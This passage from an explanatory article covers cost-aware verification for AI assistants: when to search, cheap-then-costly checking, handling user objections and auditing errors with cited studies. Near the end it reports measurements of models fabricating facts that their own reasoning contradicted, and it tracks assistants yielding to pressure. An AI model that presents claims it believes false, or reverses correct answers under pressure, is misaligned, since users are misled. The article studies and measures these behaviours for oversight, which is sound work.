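| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

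GPT-5.5 searched almost as often as the hindsight policy but gained nothing, which suggests that it searched on the wrong questions. However, the hindsight score is too high a target because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so taking the better of two results would raise the score even if searching made no difference.

Some searches made the answer worse, including about a third of those on questions GPT-OSS-120B already answered well. When the model described "Sky Blue" from memory, it wrote about the color and got every claim right. After a search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, it wrote about the club and scored 0.58.

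On a set of 314 short factual questions, requiring GPT-5.5 to search lowered its score from 0.65 to 0.57. When it could choose whether to search, it did so on 49% of the questions and scored 0.66, while the hindsight policy searched on only 11% and scored 0.76. The search tool returned only titles and short extracts, so an assistant that opens the pages might do better.

### Sharing out a limited number of searches

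Wu and colleagues also told the six open models what each search cost and how much of the budget remained. Most searched less as the price rose, but they still tended to overspend. When they had to work out how many searches they could still afford, all six failed to stay within the budget. A company should therefore enforce its limit in software.

To choose the questions better, the researchers trained a small classifier on each model's activations to predict whether the model needed help. They then gave the available searches to the questions with the highest estimated need. For comparison, they let each model choose and allowed its searches in order of arrival until the budget ran out. With enough searches for 40% of the 500 questions, the scores were:

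| Model | No search | Model's choice, in order of arrival | Highest estimated need | Search on every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Qwen3-30B-IT requested a search on 95% of questions, so the order-of-arrival rule gave searches to a nearly random 40% of the questions. The rule scored 0.74, about what random searches would be expected to score. Using as many searches as the rule, the classifier improved on this weak baseline and achieved about 70% of the benefit of searching on every question.

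Tools don't help with every hard question. On word problems with large numbers, Mistral scored 0.52 without a calculator and 0.28 when it had to use one. Assigning the calculator to the problems with the highest estimated need therefore lowered its score to 0.43, compared with 0.51 when it decided for itself when to use the tool, which it rarely did. Classifiers trained to predict the tool's utility directly were less reliable, since they had to predict both the tool's output and how the model would handle it.

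A company without access to the activations can rank answers by another signal, such as question type. Because it has to answer questions as they arrive, it can use recent traffic to set a cutoff that should lead to about the right number of searches, then adjust the cutoff during the day.

### When more searching stops helping

Even if the company picks the right questions, the assistant may search too many times on each. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* with 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. Some of those were about the future, some were based on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others were ambiguous, such as a question about the capital of Georgia that could mean the country or the US state. The correct response to these was to point out the problem or decline to answer.

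The averages for nine models were:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions handled correctly | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Cost per correct response, in token equivalents | 382 | 765 |

In token equivalents, each output token counts as one, each input token as a quarter and each search as 500. Search raised the overall share of correct responses by only about three percentage points, so each additional correct response took very roughly 7,500 token equivalents, around 20 times the average without search. A company that looks only at the average would miss this.

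The gain from searching depends heavily on how many questions are unanswerable. If only 5% were, the same rates would give a gain of about 12 points, and the case for searching would be much stronger.

When Xie and colleagues gradually raised the limit on searches by OpenAI's o4-mini from zero to 19, accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and leveled off after about seven. The model also got worse at recognizing unanswerable questions, and the cost per correct response kept rising. Raising reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled that cost, from 517 to 1,492, while overall accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.0%.

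Models also used up the budget when search results were poor. When they searched a noisy collection of web pages instead of an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, the cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high because they kept searching. For unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents suggested that there was no answer, so a model that finds nothing can easily treat that as a reason to keep searching.

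The cheapest remedy was telling the model it could decline to answer. Across six models, this instruction raised correct handling of unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 60.2% and cut the cost per correct response by about a quarter, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. A company could also limit each answer to a few searches and allow more only for consequential questions.

### A cheap check first, then a costly one

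A company can save money by running a cheap check on every answer and paying for a better check only when the cheap one gives an unclear result. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) presents a way to set the boundaries between clear and unclear results while answers are coming in.

The less resource-intensive checker gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The system rejects the answer if the score is below a lower threshold and accepts it if the score is above an upper one. If the score falls between them, the more resource-intensive checker decides. In the experiments, that second checker was either GPT-4o as a judge or a program with access to the solution.

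These thresholds can be wrong without anyone noticing. If the upper one is too low, for example, the system accepts wrong answers without sending them to the expensive checker. Hajihashemi and Shen therefore also send a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers to that checker. The system uses the results to adjust the thresholds, but not to change its decisions on those answers.

The company first chooses α, the share of wrong answers it is willing to accept. Each time the expensive checker finds a wrong answer, the system raises the upper threshold in proportion to 1 − α if the cheap score was high enough for acceptance, and otherwise lowers it in proportion to α. When α is 20%, the upward step is four times the downward one, so the two balance when one wrong answer in five gets through. The system also divides each step by the answer's chance of reaching the expensive checker.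 If it checks one in 20 of the answers it accepts, each wrong one it finds moves the threshold 20 times as far, to account for those it didn't check. The lower threshold works the same way for right answers that the system rejects.

The full system, called OMVV, chooses between two cheap checkers and gradually learns which one gives better value. It also considers how many of the other candidate answers to the same question agree. GPT-4o-mini wrote five candidate answers to each of 400 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. With both error targets at 20%, the results were:

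| | Problems solved | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Sent to the expensive checker | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cheap checker | 67.75% | 77% | 8% | 27% | 0.37 |
| Larger cheap checker | 69.75% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0.34 |
| OMVV | 73.25% | 16% | 19% | 20% | 0.31 |

Cost is measured relative to one expensive check, which counts as 1. OMVV also had the best results and the lowest cost on logic puzzles, trivia and algebra. It chose the smaller checker with a probability of 55% on the easy mathematics problems and 19% on the hard ones, without being told which were which.

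Part of the improvement may come from counting agreement among the candidate answers, because both lightweight checkers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83. The reported resource use also excludes writing five answers to every question. The checkers were small, old models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the improvement might be smaller with a stronger one.

Hajihashemi and Shen prove that the error rates stay near their targets even if the questions change over time, but the guarantee is loose until the system has seen many cases. With only 24 consequential errors a day, the company in the running example would learn slowly. A 20% target would also let about five of those errors through, costing about $2,400 a day. The company should keep separate thresholds for each grade of answer and set a much lower target for consequential ones. If a random check finds a wrong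 answer, the company should correct it for the person who received it as well as adjust the threshold.

### Where in a task to check

For an agent that works through dozens of steps, the company also has to decide when to check. Before training their small model to choose steps, Zou and colleagues tried simpler rules on the coding agent MiniMax-M2.7. Another model labelled each step by phase, such as exploring the code or fixing the fault. The agent chose among up to five actions at each selected step:

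| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| While fixing the fault | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| While closing out the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |

Each checking rule was run only once, and results without checking varied by about 1.4 points, so the differences in tasks solved could all be due to chance. The differences in cost are much larger. Checking at the end cost less than every other rule and solved at least as many tasks, so it is a sensible place to start.

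More checks can shorten a task by preventing detours, but not by enough to offset the added checking. According to Zou and colleagues, an agent that checks 15% of its own steps would have to finish in 22% fewer steps to make up for the checks. The largest reduction they measured was 19%, for an agent that checked every step. Checking can also disrupt the work. When they told the agent that a checker would choose among its proposals and asked it to vary them, it solved only about 70% of the tasks.

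An agent may also stop too early because it doesn't know how much of its budget is left. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a search agent a count of its remaining calls after every tool result. With 10 calls allowed per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of very hard web-research questions at 6.8 cents each. Without the count, it needed a limit of 100 calls to reach 12.6%, at 9.9 cents each. At the 10-call limit, the count raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents because the agent made more of the calls it was allowed. These agents had a separate budget for each question and had to stop when it ran out, which may be why the count helped them more than budget information helped the models that Wu and colleagues asked to spread a budget over 500 questions.

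It also makes sense to check before actions that change something, such as sending a payment. In *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) had agents list specific ways such an action could be wrong, then look for evidence of each before acting. For example, an agent about to split a dinner bill would look for a message from a guest who canceled. On three models, agents using this method completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as agents acting without checks, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. Costs near the top of that range make sense for payments but not for renaming a file.

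### Choosing between fast and slow models

Choosing a model is another way to divide waiting time among answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began switching automatically between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. The list doesn't include the harm an error would do. A short question about a drug dose can look simple, so a router that relies mainly on complexity might give it to the fast model.

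The router changed which models people used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported soon after the launch that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Within a week of the launch, OpenAI let paying users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. In December 2025, it removed automatic switching for people on its Free and Go plans, who then got the fast model unless they selected the slower one.

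Altman's figures suggest that few free users will choose a slower model, and such a model can replace a check only if it searches or runs code.

### Answering first and checking in the background

The assistant can avoid the delay by answering at once, running the check while the user reads, and posting a correction if it finds an error. This works only if the user sees the correction before acting on the answer.

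With a 30-second wait that costs the user 17 cents, the net gain per answer in the running example depends on how many corrections arrive in time:

| Kind of answer | Check before answering | Background check, 90% of corrections in time | Background check, 50% in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | −$0.004 | $0.14 | $0.07 |
| Consequential | $27.20 | $24.63 | $13.67 |

Working answers are better checked in the background, even if half the corrections come too late. For consequential answers, the company should make the user wait if more than about 0.6% of corrections would otherwise come too late. An agent should also finish the check before any action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

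These figures are based on the optimistic assumption that people who see a correction in time will follow it. In an experiment reported in Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the flammable materials to explain the fire.

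A correction should be hard to miss. If the assistant silently edits its earlier message, a user who has copied the answer into a report won't know that it changed. The assistant should post a new message that gives the old claim, the new one and the reason for the change, and send a notification if the user has left. It could hold back the one detail that matters, such as a deadline, until the check is finished, and give the rest of the answer in the meantime. That is probably safer than showing the deadline with a warning, since in Liao and Sundar's experiment a small warning icon alone didn't lower trust.

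If a checker flags 10% of right answers, users will see the assistant take back correct statements and may stop paying attention to its corrections. The company should therefore require stronger evidence to post a correction after a background check than to revise an answer that nobody has seen.

### Cheaper checks and the delay that remains

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the whole three-cent check became 13 times cheaper, it would cost about a quarter of a cent. Checking casual answers would then be worthwhile if at least 4.1% of them were wrong, down from 38%. The actual error rate, 4%, would still be slightly too low.

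The actual drop will probably be smaller. About a third of the three cents is the search fee, which doesn't automatically fall with the price of models. Companies also often switch to newer, more expensive models instead of running the old ones more cheaply. If only the model's share of the cost fell 13-fold, the threshold for casual answers would still be about 15%.

Cheaper tokens also don't make users' time less valuable. If a check takes 30 seconds and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, a working answer is worth checking today when its chance of error is above 6.1%. Making the check itself 13 times cheaper would lower that threshold only to 5.4%. At the lower price, cutting one second from the wait would save more than making the check free.

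## Handling objections and measuring unreported errors under routine checking

A company whose assistant checks its working and consequential answers before sending them will still get objections from users. The assistant then has conflicting evidence, because the check found no error but the user thinks there is one.

In the running example, an objection multiplies the odds of an error by 7.5. A passed check lowers them. Suppose the check raises an alarm on 80% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, the example's repair and spoil rates. Then 20% of wrong answers pass it, along with 99% of right ones. A working answer starts with a 6% chance of being wrong, so after a passed check and an objection the odds of an error are

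(0.06 / 0.94) × (0.20 / 0.99) × 7.5 ≈ 0.097,

which is a probability of about 9%. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Working answer | Chance of error before an objection | After an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Not checked | 6% | 32% |
| Checked and confirmed | 1.3% | 9% |
| Changed by the check | 16% | 59% |

A 9% chance of error is well above the 2.0% threshold for working answers, so another check can be worthwhile if it differs from the first. An independent check with the same rates would gain about 28 cents, or 11 cents if the user has to wait 30 seconds. Repeating the first check would gain much less, because the same search will probably return the same outdated page. If the repeat caught one in ten of the errors the first check missed and spoiled no correct answers, it would gain 1.4 cents, and three seconds of waiting would cancel that out.

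A different check could be opening the museum's own website instead of searching again, or running a program instead of asking a second model. When a user objects to a consequential answer that passed its check, the chance of error rises to about 12%. A $5 human review that corrects 90% of errors would then save about $52.

The last row of the table shows that when the check has changed an answer, there is a 16% chance that the original draft was right, and an objection raises that to 59%. If a user objects to a changed answer, the assistant should therefore compare both versions with the source.

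The ratio of 7.5 is the least certain figure here. It may be too high, because an error that got past a check may also be harder for users to notice. At the ratio of 1.7 that Huang found when an assistant had endorsed the user's position, an objection would raise the chance of error only from 1.3% to 2.1%. But 7.5 may also be too low, because a user who disputes a checked answer may know something that no search could find. A company can settle this by recording how often disputed answers that passed a check turn out to be wrong.

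### Choosing between a question and a check

In their categories of feedback, Liu and colleagues separate messages that only declare an answer wrong from those that also say how to correct it. The distinction is useful here because the two call for different responses:

| The user's message | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Names a fault, such as a different closing time on Sundays | Test that point |
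| Calls an answer with one main claim wrong | Run an independent check |
| Calls a ten-part travel plan wrong | Ask which part |
| Repeats the objection after the check, with nothing new | Keep the answer and show the evidence |

Showing the evidence for an answer helps even if the user stays unconvinced, because the user can then raise a specific objection that the assistant can test. For example, a user who sees that the closing time came from the museum's winter schedule can point out that it is July. If the assistant recorded its evidence before the user replied, it can quote that record.

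Vague objections are harder, since the assistant can either ask the user or look for itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, studied this choice in agents that handle simulated requests to a shop and an airline. In one example, a customer wants a later flight. An agent that relies on questions asks for a ticket number it could have looked up, while one that relies on lookups books the wrong flight because it never asks what "later" means.

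The researchers labelled 19,022 steps that involved some uncertainty. Records, rules, calculations or the earlier conversation could settle 89.1% of them, and only the user could settle the other 10.9%. In 645 cases, the agent had asked the user for something it could have retrieved.

Their system, PROUR, has a model make five separate guesses at what the user wants. For each guess *k*, it estimates the probabilities *p*ₖ of the possible next actions, and it averages these into *p̄*. It then uses entropy, *H*, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, which is zero when one action is certain:

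uncertainty about the user's goal = *H*(*p̄*) − average of *H*(*p*ₖ)

uncertainty about the facts = average of *H*(*p*ₖ)

If each guess points clearly to a different action, the first quantity is high and the agent should ask the user. If the agent can't choose an action even when it assumes one guess is correct, the second is high and it should look for evidence. PROUR asks when the first exceeds 0.25, looks for evidence when only the second exceeds 0.20, and otherwise goes ahead. It considers asking first because what to look up can depend on the user's reply.

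| Agent | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| No added questions or checks | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Can only add checks | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Can only add questions | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Chooses between them when prompted | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 28.2% | 21.3 |

Whether questions or checks worked better depended on the type of task. The agent that could only check did better than the one that could only ask questions on airline tasks (30.0% against 26.0%), but much worse on shop tasks (15.7% against 24.3%). More intervention didn't always help. When the researchers limited PROUR to 16 uncertainty assessments per task, it completed 29.4% of the tasks, slightly more than with no limit, and the average time fell from 697 to 559 seconds.

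These agents ran on small models, the users were simulated, and the uncertainty came up during a task rather than after an objection. The 89% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of objections that a search can settle. People who object may well have private knowledge more often than customers changing a flight. But the same principle applies to objections. The assistant should ask when the possible complaints call for different checks, and shouldn't ask for anything it can find out itself. After asking, it can check the most likely complaint while the user types a reply.

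All of this depends on recognizing objections. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every later user message in a set of conversations. It found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback. A newer model would probably do better, but a company should test a classifier on human-labelled messages before using it to route objections.

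### Repeated objections

The main reason to limit repeated checks is that they will eventually produce a false alarm. If a user gets a right answer checked ten times and each check has an independent 1% chance of contradicting it, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one will. An assistant that gives in to the first unfavorable result therefore rewards users for continuing to object. Cost is a smaller concern. If the company in the example checks working and consequential answers routinely, users will dispute about 245 answers a day, and an extra three-cent check on each would cost $7 a day.

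The company should therefore limit the number of checks on each claim and weigh all the results together instead of acting on the latest. Once an independent check has confirmed an answer, further objections to the same claim shouldn't trigger another check unless they add new information. Any new detail, such as a source, an error message or a fact about the user's situation, should trigger one. For consequential answers, the user should also be able to ask for one review by a person.

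If a user disputes 40% of answers, whether or not they are correct, an objection from that user is no evidence of an error. The company could reasonably stop running extra checks when this user objects without giving a reason. It should still give the answers this user receives the same routine checks as everyone else's and test any specific point the user raises, because someone who has been wrong about football scores 20 times may be right about their own medicine.

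The company can review a random sample of closed disputes to find out whether the limit shuts out people who are right. At the example's rates, a working answer that has passed two independent checks and drawn one objection has about a 2% chance of being wrong. If the review finds that 8% were wrong, the second check is probably missing the same errors as the first.

### Passing a correction on

Objections from different people are stronger evidence of an error than repeated objections from one person, as long as the company also counts the people who didn't object. At the example's objection rates, if 100 users receive the same answer, about 15 should dispute it if it is wrong and about two if it is right. If the answer has passed a check, nine objections from those 100 people would make an error more likely than not. This assumes that people judge independently, which they don't when many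 of them share a misconception or organize a campaign. A cluster of objections should therefore prompt an investigation, and the answer should change only if the investigation finds evidence that it is wrong.

A correction that goes to many people needs stronger evidence, because a mistaken one gives them all a wrong answer. Suppose a working answer passes its first check, a user objects, and an independent check contradicts the answer. The chance that the answer is wrong is now 89%. That is enough to correct one user's answer, but an 11% risk of misinforming 100 people is high. If a reviewer who judges nine in ten cases correctly then agrees that the answer is wrong, the chance rises to nearly 99%.

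The company next has to find the other recipients. Searching for the exact wording of the question will miss most of them, so the company should search for the faulty claim and for answers that relied on the same source. It should confirm that each match has the error, since an answer about the museum's Sunday hours may be right even if an answer about its weekday hours is wrong. The notice can take the same form as a correction after a background check, without revealing who objected.

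Some corrections are not worth sending to users. If reading a notice takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, each notice costs the user about 5.6 cents. If half of the recipients have already acted on the answer, a notice about a ten-cent error saves at most five cents on average, while one about a $5 error saves up to $2.50. The company can skip notices for most casual errors and start with the recipients who have the most to lose and still have time to act.

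A company also needs to stop its assistant from repeating a wrong answer. It could store the correction where the assistant will find it, with a date after which someone must confirm it again, since a corrected fact, such as a closing time, can also go out of date. When the company changes models, it should retest the questions that were answered wrongly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported such a test for GPT-5.6 Sol, using ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The test measured whether the model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. This suggests that fixing known errors is easier than preventing new ones, so a company should track the two separately.

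### Auditing the answers nobody disputes

The number of objections can't show how many answers are wrong. Seventy justified objections a day could mean that users noticed 15% of 466 errors or 5% of 1,400. If the number of objections falls, the assistant may have improved, or its errors may have become more convincing.

An *audit* avoids this problem by checking randomly chosen answers, including those that nobody disputed. Suppose the company audits 400 undisputed answers and finds 16 errors. The estimated error rate is 4%, but another 400 answers would give a somewhat different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *r* in a sample of *n*, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

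[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The interval here is 2.5% to 6.4%. Narrowing it to about one percentage point either side would require roughly 1,500 answers, because halving the width takes about four times the sample.

A single sample also contains too few consequential answers. They make up only 3% of the example's answers, so the sample of 400 would include about 12. Even if all 12 were right, the true error rate for consequential answers could be as high as 24%. The company should therefore sample each class separately. If it audited 400 consequential answers and found ten errors, the interval for their error rate would be 1.4% to 4.5%. Even the lower end is above the 1.2% threshold for checking, so a second, different check on every consequential answer would be worthwhile. The company can estimate the overall error rate by multiplying each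 class's error rate by its share of all answers and adding the results.

At $5 per answer, each sample of 400 costs $2,000. Casual answers don't justify that expense, because their errors cost about $28 a day in total. A sample of 100 would be enough to notice if casual answers got much worse. The consequential errors that remain after routine checking still cost about $3,800 a day, so they warrant most of the auditing effort.

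The audit has to use better evidence than the routine check, or it will miss the same errors. A model can do much of the grading if people measure its mistakes on a subsample that includes answers it passed as well as answers it flagged. If the grader flags a share *s* of wrong answers and *f* of right ones, and flags a share *q* overall, the true error rate is

(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For instance, a grader that catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of correct answers will flag 8% of answers when only 4% are wrong. Without the correction, the company would think its assistant makes twice as many errors as it does.

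### Published audits of ChatGPT

OpenAI has published several measurements based on real ChatGPT use. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company ran its models on prompts representative of production conversations, with web browsing switched on. A grading model that could search the web listed the factual claims in each response and marked minor and major errors. Human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of the claims they assessed. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more genuine errors than the reviewers did. OpenAI gives these results:

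| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |

Error rates depend on what the audit counts. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the share of faulty claims fell by about a quarter, and the share of responses with a major error fell by nearly half. A checking policy usually needs the rate per response, because a user may rely on any part of an answer.

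OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five areas, including finance and tax, law, and current events. If that rate is per claim, as in the first card, a response with seven claims could still have up to a 7% chance of containing an error.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a larger study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, looked at misbehavior more than at honest mistakes. It analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, sampling user messages uniformly and using GPT-5 Thinking to grade the replies. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies, or 0.3%. This is far below the error rates in the table because it counts only claims that the model presented as true although its reasoning indicated otherwise, which excludes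 errors such as a wrong date that its reasoning treated as correct.

The study does provide evidence for random sampling. Before a release, the researchers removed the old model's replies from sampled conversations, had the new model write its own, and used the results to forecast how often each kind of misbehavior would occur. For categories of prohibited content, such as harassment, they compared these forecasts with results from prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them, which resemble a collection of complaints. Where the real rate changed by at least half, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the chosen prompts.

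Forecasts can't replace an audit after release, though. Williams and colleagues predicted 127 fabrications per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, well under half the number they later measured. The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data, so the rates may not hold for them.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For these rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where failures are more likely, then correcting for it in the estimate. For example, a company that samples medical questions at ten times the usual rate would give each one a tenth of the usual weight.

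OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reports results on three separate sets of prompts and notes that they don't show how common errors are in production. One set represented conversations that depend heavily on facts, one came from user reports of errors, and one contained difficult, high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller new model, made over 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on the high-stakes questions but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets. A company that relied only on the user reports would have underestimated the improvement on high-stakes questions, and with another model it could just as easily miss a decline. Such tests are good for comparing models, but a company still needs a random sample of its own traffic to estimate the error probability that its checking rule uses.

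### What to track

Five measures cover most of what can go wrong with the policy:

| Measure | How to obtain it | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among undisputed answers, by class | Random audits | The routine check misses too much or spoils too much |
| False reversals | Review disputes in which the assistant changed its answer | The assistant yields to pressure |
| Repairs per dollar, by class | Compare drafts with final answers in the audit | Checks go to the wrong answers |
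| Delay, by class | Time every answer, and report the slowest 5% as well as the median | Users wait for checks that aren't worth it |
| Accuracy gap between users who object and users who don't | Audit similar questions from both groups | Corrections still depend on complaining |

At the example's rates, the undisputed error rate under routine checking should be about 3.5% for casual answers, 1.9% for working ones and 2.2% for consequential ones. The consequential rate is higher than the working rate because consequential answers were wrong more often to begin with.

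The number of repairs is misleading unless the company weights it by stakes. Checks repair about 1.6 working answers per dollar and 2.1 consequential ones, so the two look nearly equal, but each consequential repair saves 100 times as much. The company should also subtract the answers that the checks spoil.

The accuracy gap between users who object and those who don't is best measured among people whose first draft was wrong, as the share who end up with a right answer. Comparing all disputed answers with all undisputed ones would make objectors look badly served, because disputed answers are more often wrong from the start. When the company checks only after objections, the share is 80% for users who object and zero for those who don't. With routine checks on working answers and an independent second check after an objection, it is 96% and 80%. Passing on confirmed corrections would narrow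 the gap further.
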